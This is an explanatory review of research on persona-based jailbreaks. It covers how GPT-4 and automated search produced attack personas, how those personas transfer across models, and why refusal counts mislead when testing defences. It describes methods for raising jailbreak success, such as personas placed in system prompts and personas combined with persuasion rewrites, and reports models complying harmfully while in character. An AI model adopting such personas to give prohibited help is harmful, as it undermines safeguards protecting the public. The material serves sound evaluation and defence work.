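# Testing defences against persona-based jailbreaks, and how attack personas transfer between models

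## What a persona attack is and why a refusal is hard to interpret

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a large language model's safeguards. A persona-based jailbreak does this by telling the model to play a character who would answer requests the model normally refuses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured eleven attacks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Role-play and template prompts drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, the highest figure of any category. Attacks that encode the request or scramble its wording did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

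Developers defend against persona attacks by adding instructions, training the model further, or altering its internal computation while it answers. To test a defence, a tester usually sends role-play prompts to the defended model and counts the refusals. The count is hard to interpret because the model may refuse for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, the prompts may have been too weak to work even on the undefended model.

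### Instructions, refusals and characters

A chat model reads a single text that special markers divide into messages. The system prompt comes first and is usually written by the company or person who deploys the model. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark on conflicting instructions, says it typically contains the model's role, its task, the output format and safety guidelines, all meant to hold for the whole conversation. The user message follows. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), system prompts typically set limits on what the model may do, while user messages typically contain requests. Where the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the system prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user instruction meant to override a system instruction to "be safe".

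Models also refuse harmful requests when nobody has written a safety instruction, so that description is slightly too simple. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) sent plain harmful requests to four models. Three had a system prompt that said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the fourth, Gemma, had no system prompt. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%. Those refusals come from training. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they train it on example conversations and reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer. If the examples and ratings favour declining harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to decline them. The text around a request can strengthen or weaken this tendency.

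Models also learn to prioritise the system prompt through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a model trained on examples of ranked instructions with one whose system prompt only stated the ranking. The trained model was much more robust, and adding the ranking to its system prompt sometimes helped further. Models can still give the user's request too much weight, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes and tries to correct.

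*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation of why a model trained to refuse will also adopt other personas. Pre-training on human writing teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, refusing harmful requests is part of how the Assistant behaves, and the other characters can still be called up. Anthropic, which published the theory, is confident that it covers an important part of present behaviour, but less confident that it is complete or will stay true as post-training grows longer. A simpler explanation, which does not rely on a theory of characters, is that post-training rewards following instructions, and "answer as a ship's captain" is an instruction. Developers also train some models specifically for role-play because users want it, so they have good reason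 to keep the ability that an attack persona draws on.

### The attack persona and three things it resembles

An attack persona is a character description given to a model, called the target model, to get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The persona is separate from the request, so an attacker can reuse it with many different questions. People write these personas by hand, and since the persona-modulation experiments of 2023, language models have written them too.

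The technique most similar to a persona attack is a fictional frame, which wraps a story or scenario around one request, with or without a character for the model to play. Most role-play jailbreaks mix the two, and published results seldom separate them. To do so, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts, divided each into a persona, a scenario and a closing block of task rules and output instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four models with two public sets of harmful requests. Adding the scenario to the closing block raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing block to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4 points. The persona therefore added the least once the other parts were present, but four prompts with professional settings, such as military intelligence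 or a security exercise, are weak evidence about other kinds of character. Still, a defence that stops a role-play prompt may have worked against the scenario or the closing block, leaving the persona's effect untested.

The word "persona" has a different meaning in automated red-teaming. Red-teaming means probing a system with hostile inputs before release, and in the automated version one model writes the test prompts for another. In *PersonaTeaming* by Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), the model that writes the prompts is given the persona. GPT-4o rewrites a harmful prompt as a political strategist or a yoga instructor might put it, and the target receives only the rewritten text, with no instruction to adopt a persona. A high success rate in such a study is evidence about the effect of varied phrasing, but it doesn't show whether the target would keep refusing while in character.

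A persona can also shift during a conversation. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) planted question-and-answer pairs in the chat history to push a model away from the personality its system prompt had assigned. They scored the change with personality questionnaires, which measure traits and contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse.

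### Two rates that do not add up to one

Take a set of *N* harmful requests, and let *q* be one of them and *p* a persona. The tester sends *p* together with *q*, once or several times, and a judge (a person, a model or a fixed rule) labels each response. Let *r*(*q*, *p*) be the share of those responses that the judge counts as refusals and *h*(*q*, *p*) the share that it counts as harmful. Averaging over the requests gives the refusal rate and the attack success rate of the persona:

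RR(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *r*(*q*, *p*)

ASR(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*q*, *p*)

ASR(∅), where ∅ means no persona, is the share of responses to direct requests that are harmful. The difference ASR(*p*) − ASR(∅) measures how much harm the persona added. Maple and colleagues call this difference the Resilience Gap and compute it from safe responses instead of unsafe ones, which gives the same result. Across all their models and attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

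Subtracting refusals from the total does not give the attack success rate, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. The model may misunderstand the request, continue the story without answering, or answer too vaguely to help anyone. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore give such responses a third label and measure harmful answers separately. A response can also open with a disclaimer, decline in general terms, and then supply the dangerous detail. For this reason, Maple and colleagues treat refusal only as an intermediate signal, and score separately whether a response makes the harmful act seem acceptable and whether it gives usable help.

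The choice between the two measures can change the conclusion about a defence. In one experiment in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an intervention that strengthened refusal inside the model cut the success rate of persona role-play by more than half, to 30.0%. The judge assessed whole answers and counted those that drifted into harmful content as successful attacks. A count of refusal phrases would have given a different figure. Judges of whole answers also make substantial errors. Compared with human labels, the automated judge that Maple and colleagues used marked 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as harmful.

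### Ninety-five refusals in a hundred

Suppose a defended model refuses 95 of 100 harmful role-play prompts. The figures in this example are invented, but the situation is common.

If the same model without the defence refused 20 of the same prompts, then at least 75 prompts went from being answered to being refused when the defence was switched on. If the undefended model refused 94, the defence added only one refusal, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. (The standard error of the difference would be about three refusals if the two sets of responses were independent.) The test could hardly distinguish an excellent defence from a useless one, because there were only six prompts left for the defence to act on. In both cases, the tester can truthfully report a refusal rate of 95% under role-play attack.

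A reader therefore needs at least the undefended baseline, meaning the result of the same attack on the same model without the defence, and also needs to know how often that model refuses the same requests when they are sent directly. Suppose the undefended model refused 20 of 100 role-play prompts, and also refused only 20 of the 100 underlying requests when the tester sent them directly. The persona then had no visible effect, because the model was already answering most of these requests. A defence that raises refusals to 95 has made the model more cautious, which may be welcome, but this does not show that the model resists a persona. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that role-play can only reverse a refusal that exists, so they compare only requests that the model refuses when sent directly.

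A further trouble is that a model can refuse nearly everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate caution from discernment with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. Then

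*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that it is readier to refuse anything.

If we add 100 harmless role-play prompts to the example, the undefended model might refuse 20 of the harmful prompts and 1 of the harmless ones, while the defended model refuses 95 and 60. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rises sharply, but *d′* falls slightly, from about 1.48 to 1.39. Nearly all the change is in *c*, which falls from 1.58 to −0.95. The defended model is no better at telling harmful role-play prompts from harmless ones, and it refuses more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a milder version of this in 13 real models, where changing the system prompt moved *c* much more, and more consistently,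 than *d′*. Most of their requests had no attack persona, so the finding is a reason to measure over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) in a role-play test, but it doesn't replace that measurement.

Even a large and selective rise in refusals may have a different cause from the one the tester assumes. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write attack success as a function, ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*), of the model, the attack, and the state that earlier text has put the model in. They used automated search to prepare attacks against seven models in their default state. They then reran the same attacks after adding a system prompt that gave the model an ordinary personality, such as a conscientious one. None of these prompts was meant as a safety measure. On Llama-2-7B, the success of one attack rose from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B,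 the success of another fell from 54% to as little as 2%, depending on the personality. If someone had presented the prompt that produced the 2% figure as a safeguard, it would have looked very effective. Testing with direct requests would not have revealed these changes, because direct requests produced no harmful answers in any state.

This kind of confusion also occurs in careful work. In the main behavioural comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, refusals drop from the 41.0–99.4% already mentioned to 0–10.4% under role-play, but for every model except Gemma, the role-play condition also omits the system prompt. They acknowledge that the drop therefore reflects the whole change of prompt, and they hold the system prompt constant in a separate experiment on persona, scenario and closing instructions.

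Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. The data do not show why. The models may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised prompts. They may also have recognised that the prompts looked like jailbreaks and refused for that reason, whatever the prompts contained. Or the judge may have misread the answers.

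### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

How the attack was produced matters as much as the baseline. A static attack uses a set of prompts that stays the same whatever defence is being tested. It is easy to run and repeat, and it shows how well the defence works against those prompts.

A transferred attack is developed on a source model and then used unchanged on a different target, or on the same model with a defence added. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings based on how well they worked on three development models, and they report that attacks tuned to one model or family do not always work on others. One development model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight they tested, and they caution that this may have inflated its measured gap. An attack can be both static and transferred, as when a tester takes a persona written for one company's model and sends it word for word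 to another's.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker redesigns the attack, or searches for a new one, with the defence in place. This comes closest to what a determined opponent would do after the first refusals, and it takes the most effort. If the attack fails, the reason may still be that the attacker didn't search hard or well enough.

When a defended model refuses role-play, readers therefore need to know three things. The first is whether the attack was strong, meaning that the persona drew harmful answers from a model that refused the same requests when asked directly. The second is whether the attack transferred, meaning that it would have worked on this particular target with the defence switched off. The third is whether the defence caused the refusals, or whether the model would have refused as often after some other change to its prompt, or refused harmless characters just as readily.

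## Personas written with GPT-4 and tried on Claude 2 and Vicuna

For *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (November 2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write attack personas, which they tried on GPT-4 itself, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Anthropic retired Claude 2 on July 21, 2025, according to its page *Model deprecations*. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models people use now. They are still a good starting point because the study ran the same personas on all three models with no defence added, so a reader can see how well the result on one model predicts the result on another.

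### How GPT-4 wrote the personas

The attack has four steps. The attacker picks a category of harm, writes a request in that category, thinks of a character who would willingly answer it, and writes a prompt that tells the target model to become that character. For disinformation, one character was an aggressive propagandist. The authors estimate that a successful attack takes one to four hours by hand. They automated everything after the first step. A single jailbreak prompt made GPT-4 act as a research assistant, and GPT-4 then wrote the requests, personas and prompts. In early trials, GPT-3.5 generally failed at this work.

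The study covered 43 categories of content that model providers prohibit, from promoting xenophobia to spreading malware. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one request and five personas, and for each persona it wrote three prompts. Each target model answered every prompt three times, giving 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 responses per category and 43 × 45 = 1,935 per model. The study counted all of these responses, not just the best. As a baseline, each model also answered every request 20 times with no persona, giving 860 responses in all. Generating the 45 persona responses for a category cost less than $3 and took less than ten minutes.

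For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the persona went into the system prompt. Claude 2 did not support system prompts, so it received the persona in the user message.

GPT-4 was also used to classify whether each response contained harmful content of the named category. The authors checked its classifications against their own labels for 300 responses. Of the responses it marked as harmful, 91% were harmful, but it caught only 66% of the harmful ones. The authors therefore regard their harmful rates as lower bounds.

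### The harmful rates

| Model | Direct request | With persona | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 42.25 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 35.69 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 59.63 |

One sentence in the body of the paper mistakenly swaps the two figures, giving 35.92% for Claude and 61.03% for Vicuna. The abstract and the results table both have them as above, and the paragraph containing the error goes on to call Vicuna the least vulnerable of the three models.

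The paper's best-known figure is that personas made GPT-4's harmful answers 185 times as frequent. That ratio depends on a baseline of only two harmful responses out of 860 (0.23%). If the judge had marked four, the ratio would have been about half as large. Ratios also rank the models misleadingly, because Claude 2's rate rose only about 44-fold from a higher baseline, yet Claude 2 gave many more harmful answers than GPT-4. The difference in percentage points avoids both problems.

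The 1,935 responses per model are also weaker evidence than 1,935 independent responses would be, because all 45 responses in a category answer the same request. The standard error of GPT-4's rate is about 5 percentage points when calculated from the published rates for the 43 categories, whereas it would be about 1 if every response were independent. Claude 2's rate is 18.6 points higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's is 6.6 points higher than Vicuna's. The same method gives standard errors of about 4 and 3 points for these differences. Claude 2 was clearly the most vulnerable to these prompts, but the order of GPT-4 and Vicuna is less certain.

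The harmful rate varied far more between categories than between models. Averaged over the three models, it was 96.30% for promoting xenophobia, 82.96% for promoting disinformation campaigns, 10.37% for spreading malware and 0% for promoting cannibalism. In 36 of the 43 categories, each of the three models gave at least one harmful answer.

### What "transfer" meant

*Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation*, a workshop version, describes its prompts in the abstract as "fully transferable" to Claude 2 and Vicuna. In many transferred attacks, the attacker first tunes the prompt on the source model, as *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) later did with a genetic algorithm. GPT-4 wrote the 2023 prompts without this tuning or any other feedback from a target, and the authors did not discard the ones that failed. They call GPT-4 the primary target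 only because they developed the method while experimenting on it.

GPT-4 is therefore a source model in a weak sense. The method may still favour it, since its designers learned what worked by watching GPT-4, and a model may write prompts that work well on itself. But no search fitted individual prompts to GPT-4's peculiarities, so they had less effectiveness to lose on another model.

"Fully transferable" is still too strong a description. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) defines a jailbreak as transferable when success on the source model implies success on the target. Shah and colleagues report average rates, which cannot establish that, and their results by category contain large exceptions. Personas for the ableism category drew harmful answers from GPT-4 every time but from Vicuna only a third of the time. For harassment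 and bullying, the rate was 2.22% on GPT-4 and 75.56% on Claude 2. A tester who kept only the prompts that worked on GPT-4 would have discarded nearly all of the harassment and bullying prompts, even though they usually worked on Claude 2.

### Two transferred attacks on Claude 2

Four months earlier, Claude 2 had looked very hard to jailbreak. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of odd-looking text that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests when added to them. They ran the search on two such models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. Even when a request counted as successful if any one of several strings worked, only 2.1% (about eight requests) succeeded on Claude 2, compared with 46.9% on GPT-4 and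 86.6% on GPT-3.5. None of the requests succeeded on Claude 2 when sent without an added string.

The personas worked better on Claude 2 than on GPT-4, although the results above would have suggested that Claude 2 was much safer. Resisting one transferred attack is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist another, even when the first attack worked on several other models.

Zou and colleagues had warned that the low figure might mislead. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. The strings may therefore have suited OpenAI's models better than Anthropic's. Zou and colleagues also noticed what appeared to be a content filter in Claude's chat interface, and they got one harmful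 answer from Claude 2 by playing a word game with it before using a string. They suggested testing their explanation by building imitations of Claude and GPT-4, developing attacks on those, and seeing whether these attacks transfer better to the originals.

Angell and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on open-weight models. They trained one model to imitate another's answers, using only harmless instructions. For instance, they trained Qwen-2.5 7B to imitate Llama-3.1 8B. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model transferred better to the imitated model after this training than before it. This supports the explanation in general, but it doesn't establish what happened with Claude 2.

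Shah and colleagues say their own result also supports the explanation. The result does show that Claude 2 was not especially robust, but it is much weaker evidence about why the strings had failed. If similarity between models decided everything, personas written by GPT-4 should have worked best on GPT-4, but they worked better on Claude 2. The kind of attack may matter more. A persona is ordinary prose, which any capable chat model can follow, whereas a string found by search may exploit an oddity of the models used in the search. In a later version of their study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues report that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ones that put the request into a cipher. They give a similar explanation, that attacks in natural language use what models have in common.

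The difference between 2.1% and 61.03% does not measure how much stronger the personas were, because the two studies used different requests and judges and counted successes differently. Zou and colleagues sent explicit instructions to do harm, while many of the requests in the persona study were mild. Neither study tried the personas with those explicit instructions, and Claude 2 might have given far fewer harmful answers to them.

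A wider comparison by Angell and colleagues helps interpret a failed transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models, with ten responses to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by how often the same harmless prompts were close neighbours in both models' internal representations. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. When they were less similar, it was only sometimes a good guide. If an attack from a dissimilar model fails, the target may therefore be robust or merely different from that model. Failure is more informative when the attack came from a model very similar to the target, or when other attacks of the same kind are known to work on the target.

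### Mild requests and missing safeguards

GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit requests. For the category of advocating genocide, it wrote a question asking for the target model's thoughts on population control methods. For animal abuse, it asked for a description of a person interacting with an animal. A model can answer such questions harmlessly, and without a persona it may well have done so. The harmful rate of 0.23% on direct requests therefore does not show that GPT-4 refused the rest, and the study does not report refusal rates.

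The persona rates therefore don't measure how often a persona overturned a refusal. In many of these cases, the harmful content came from the persona itself. For example, when a model was told to play an extremist and then asked about the effects of extreme beliefs, it praised them. Such answers are real failures because providers prohibit them, but they are weak evidence that the same persona would get a model to give dangerous instructions that it normally withholds.

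The results by category only partly fit this reading. Many of the highest rates were for propaganda and prejudice, and theft, malware and identity theft all stayed below 20%. But advice on illegal activities reached 62.22%, and encouraging human trafficking reached 63.70%. Each category was tested with only one request, so these differences could come from either the kind of harm or the wording of the request.

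The judge scored only the first reply after each request, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. In a second version, a person corrected GPT-4's drafts and kept talking to the target model. This took 10 to 30 minutes and produced harmful answers on topics where the automatic version had done badly, including drug synthesis. Shah and colleagues give examples of these answers but no success rate.

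Other choices made the attacker's task easier than it would be against many finished products. The authors used no safety instruction and none of the optional moderation tools that providers offer for screening text. On GPT-4 and Vicuna, the attack persona filled the system prompt in place of a deploying company's rules, so those two results describe an attacker who can write the system prompt through direct programming access. Claude 2's result is closer to the position of an ordinary user, because the persona came in the user message. It is unknown whether that placement helped or hindered the attack, since the authors had no other way to give Claude 2 the persona.

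The study measured the personas' effect without any defence in place, so it provides baselines but no evidence about whether a defence works. Claude 2 often responded harmfully to the personas, so a safety instruction would have had many harmful answers to prevent. In the category of encouraging theft, GPT-4 and Vicuna gave no harmful answers even with the personas, so a safety instruction could not have lowered their rates.

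### Reuse on newer models

The authors withheld their prompts from the paper, but in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used 1,100 pairs of persona and question from the prompt set to test a defence that acts on a model's internal state. Before applying the defence, they measured three newer open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of responses were harmful with the personas, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% with the questions alone.

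Nobody had fitted the personas to these three models, but they worked on all of them, and at higher rates than on any of the 2023 models. This does not show that the newer models were less safe, because Lu and colleagues used a different judge and probably different questions. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 responses. They mention 44 categories where the 2023 paper lists 43, and in another experiment they took 440 harmful questions from the same set, about ten times as many as the original design describes. One of the 440 is an open request for help making a ransomware attack succeed.

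## Personas found by automated search: fewer refusals, little more harm

The 2023 persona study counted harmful answers but not refusals. Two years later, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* reported both for the same responses, and the personas looked more effective when judged by refusals than by harmful answers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used an automated search to repeatedly vary a pool of character descriptions and keep the ones that the target model refused least. They ran it once on GPT-4o-mini and once on GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024, and took the best persona from each run. Unlike the 2023 personas, which each suited one category of harm, the new ones were not tied to any particular request, so the team could put a single persona in the system prompt and send every harmful request after it. The main experiments used no defence, but the team also tested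 the personas against safety instructions.

### Two measures of the same responses

The researchers tested each persona on AdvBench, a public set of 520 direct requests for harmful help, and on 1,200 prompts from the TrustLLM benchmark. The paper describes the TrustLLM prompts as jailbreak prompts, so they may already disguise the request in some other way before a persona is added. The search for personas used a separate 200 TrustLLM prompts.

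Each target model gave one response per prompt. A classifier supplied with TrustLLM labelled the responses that contained a refusal. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response was safe, which gives the attack success rate. It also scored each response's harm from 1 to 5, where 1 means the model declined or steered the conversation towards something acceptable.

| Target and test set | Refusals, without → with persona | Attack success, without → with persona | Mean harm score, without → with persona |
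|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% → 1.3% | 4.8% → 5.0% | 1.10 → 1.22 |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 4.4% | 1.10 → 1.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% → 3.4% | 22.5% → 28.8% | 1.57 → 1.85 |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% → 2.2% | 25.7% → 33.5% | 1.38 → 2.04 |

On AdvBench, the personas cut GPT-4o-mini's refusals from about 513 to about 7, while its harmful responses went from about 25 to about 26. GPT-4o's harmful responses rose from about 19 to about 23, which could easily be due to chance. A test that counted only refusals would therefore suggest that the personas had almost completely removed the models' safeguards, while one that counted only harmful responses would suggest that they had almost no effect.

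Harm did rise on TrustLLM, by 6.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 7.8 for GPT-4o. If the responses are independent, both rises are more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The personas may have made a disguise already in the prompts more effective. They may also have worked better on TrustLLM because the search used prompts from that benchmark. The rise in harm is still less than a tenth of the fall in refusals.

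### Declining in character

A model can decline to help in ways that the classifier does not label as refusals. The personas that won the search were playful and whimsical, not villainous. In one of the paper's examples, a model playing such a character responds to a request about identity theft by joking that the idea is illegal, suggesting that the user learn to protect their own identity instead, and changing the subject. The classifier did not label this a refusal, but the response contained nothing harmful, so Zhang and colleagues do not regard such responses as successful jailbreaks.

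The search probably encouraged this, because it kept personas that lowered the refusal rate, whether the model complied or only declined in a different tone. By the end of the GPT-4o run, 30 of the 35 personas called for self-deprecating humour, compared with 3 at the start. Humour makes a stock apology less likely, but it has no obvious connection with whether the model will explain a crime.

Other responses open with a refusal and still give the harmful details, so the refusal and harm rates can add up to more than 100%. On TrustLLM without a persona, 90.9% of GPT-4o's responses counted as refusals and 25.7% as harmful, so at least 16.6% counted as both.

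Some of that overlap is probably judge error. In a test of GPTFuzzer, a reusable jailbreak template, on GPT-4o, the judge marked 43.1% of the TrustLLM responses as unsafe, but the mean harm score was only 1.34. The lowest possible score is 1, so at most 34% of the responses can have scored higher. The same judge therefore marked at least 9% of the responses as unsafe under one set of instructions and gave them the safest possible score under another. Its input included the harmful prompt as well as the response, which may have led it to mark some refusals as unsafe.

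The judge may also have missed harm. A manual check of 100 of its decisions confirmed 49 of the 50 marked harmful and 46 of the 50 marked harmless. If 8% of the responses marked harmless were harmful, the true rate for GPT-4o-mini with its persona on AdvBench would be about 12.5%, not 5.0%. But that 8% comes from only four responses, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. A whimsical answer is also probably harder to judge than a plain refusal, so the judge may have missed more harm with the persona than without it. The personas could therefore have added several points of harm on AdvBench that the published figures do not show, though far less than the 97-point fall in refusals.

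### Searching for harm instead

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search on GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that produced the most responses judged harmful. On TrustLLM, the selected persona had an attack success rate of 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the persona chosen for few refusals. But the model refused 23.7% of the prompts with the new persona and only 3.4% with the old one, so a tester who ranked attacks by refusals would have picked the less harmful persona.

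The size of this advantage is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini was the target and also judged the responses, both during the search and in the final evaluation. The search may partly have found ways to produce text that GPT-4o-mini wrongly rates as harmful. The winning character was also charming in a threatening way, and its menacing tone could have led the judge to rate a response as harmful even when it contained no useful help.

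### Four transfers

The researchers then tried the personas unchanged on other models. They used the GPT-4o-mini persona on GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the GPT-4o persona on DeepSeek-V3.

They also combined each persona with a persuasion-based attack, which rewrites a request so that it appears to have a respectable purpose, such as research or prevention. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and the persona went into the system prompt as before. These are the results on AdvBench:

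| Source → target | Refusals, without → with persona | Attack success, without → with persona | Attack success of persuasion, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 54.6% → 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 59.8% → 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini → Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 49.3% → 80.5% |
| GPT-4o → DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 63.6% |

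Measured by refusals, the persona transferred almost perfectly to GPT-4o, fairly well to Qwen and hardly at all to Llama, but the order is different when measured by harm. Qwen was the only target where the persona alone clearly produced more harmful responses, from about 1 to about 50 out of 520, although Qwen still refused a quarter of the requests. On TrustLLM, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 90.9% to 18.6%, but the attack success rate barely changed (25.7% and 25.9%). Llama's refusals fell much less, from 93.4% to 74.7%, but the attack success rate rose from 24.0% to 36.4%.

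The abstract of *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* says that the personas reduce refusal rates by 50–70% "across multiple LLMs". On TrustLLM, transferring the personas lowered refusal rates by 72.3 percentage points on GPT-4o, 55.3 on DeepSeek-V3 and 50.5 on Qwen, which roughly matches this range. The fall on Llama was 18.7 points, well below it.

The results for GPT-4o also show that a model can easily look robust because the attack is weak. Before the search, the best of the 35 starting personas reduced GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench to 47.5%, but left GPT-4o refusing 93.7%. A tester who had only those 35 personas could have reported that GPT-4o resists persona attacks. After the search, one persona reduced GPT-4o's refusals to 0.8%, and the persona from GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well without adjustment.

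Refusal rates also depend on where the persona is placed. On GPT-4o-mini, the lowest refusal rate for any starting persona was 47.5% in the system prompt, 62.7% at the beginning of the user message and 84.8% at the end. An attack that works for someone who controls the system prompt may therefore be much less effective for an ordinary user, even on the same model.

### Why Llama's refusals were misleading

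Llama-3.1-8B looks robust to the persona alone. It still refused 87.5% of the AdvBench requests, and its harmful responses rose only from about 24 to about 29. A developer who added a safety instruction before trying this persona could easily have credited the instruction with refusals that the model would have given anyway.

The same persona had a large effect when combined with persuasion, raising the share of requests that drew harmful responses from 49.3% with persuasion alone to 80.5%. That is about 160 more harmful responses out of 520, far more than chance would explain. The gain was the largest among the four target models, although the persona alone had reduced this model's refusals the least.

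Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse, which makes it easier for another attack to succeed. Consistent with this, adding the persona to persuasion attacks cut Llama's refusals from 61.7% to 23.3%, more than enough to account for the extra harmful responses. A request can fail because the model refuses outright, or because it still treats the request as harmful and avoids the substance in a friendlier tone. The persona seems to mostly reduce outright refusals, while persuasion makes the request look less harmful, so using only one may leave the other reason for failure in place.

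The authors compared the searched persona only with no persona, so this explanation still needs a control with an ordinary persona. Park and colleagues found that an ordinary personality in the system prompt can greatly change how well another attack works, so some of Llama's increase might have appeared with almost any character. The authors also examined how Llama processed one request, for a tool that writes fake reviews. Without the persona, the words about fake reviews had the most influence on the output, by a gradient-based measure. With the persona, words about its playful style had the most influence, and the model answered. The authors say this shift explains why models respond instead of refusing. One request is weak evidence for that, especially since Llama still refused most AdvBench requests with this persona.

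The transfer results do not include harm scores, so the figure of 80.5% also does not mean that four out of five responses contained useful instructions. The earlier experiments do include harm scores. When a persona was added to persuasion in those experiments, more responses contained something the judge labelled unsafe, but the mean harm score hardly changed. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 54.6% to 71.2% with its own persona, while its mean harm score fell from 3.30 to 3.14. GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate rose from 48.1% to 68.1%, and its mean harm score went from 3.10 to 3.13.

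Combining attacks did not always help either. With the GPTFuzzer template on TrustLLM, adding the persona lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate from 43.1% to 40.7%. Adding the persona selected for harm to persuasion did not help on GPT-4o-mini, where the rate was 44.1% without it and 43.7% with it. How well a persona does alone therefore does not reliably predict whether it will strengthen another attack.

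### Strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues give the most systematic account of why some jailbreaks transfer. They compared 20 open-weight models and related transfer to how strong a jailbreak is on the source model and how similar the source and target models are.

To measure strength, they take a jailbreak prompt *x* built from a harmful request *q*, and collect ten responses *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ from model *M*. A judge gives each response a score *J* between 0 (safe or irrelevant) and 1 (fully helpful and harmful). Then

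strength(*x*, *M*) = (1/10) Σ *J*(*q*, *r*ⱼ)

success(*x*, *M*) = max *J*(*q*, *r*ⱼ)

Strength is the average score, and success is the score of the worst response. The distinction matters because responses to the same prompt vary so much: for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues collected only one response per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average over 520 requests but not to show which requests a persistent attacker could eventually get answered.

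To measure similarity, they take 10,000 harmless prompts and find, for each one, the 100 others whose internal representations are closest to it in each model. If *G*(*A*) is the set of all these neighbour pairs in model *A*, then

similarity(*A*, *B*) = |*G*(*A*) ∩ *G*(*B*)| / |*G*(*A*) ∪ *G*(*B*)|

A value of 0.28 means that, on average, about 44 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Every prompt is harmless, so the measure should not simply reflect how the two models refuse.

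The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They counted a prompt as successful if at least one response scored 0.5 or more. For all 380 combinations of source and target, they calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

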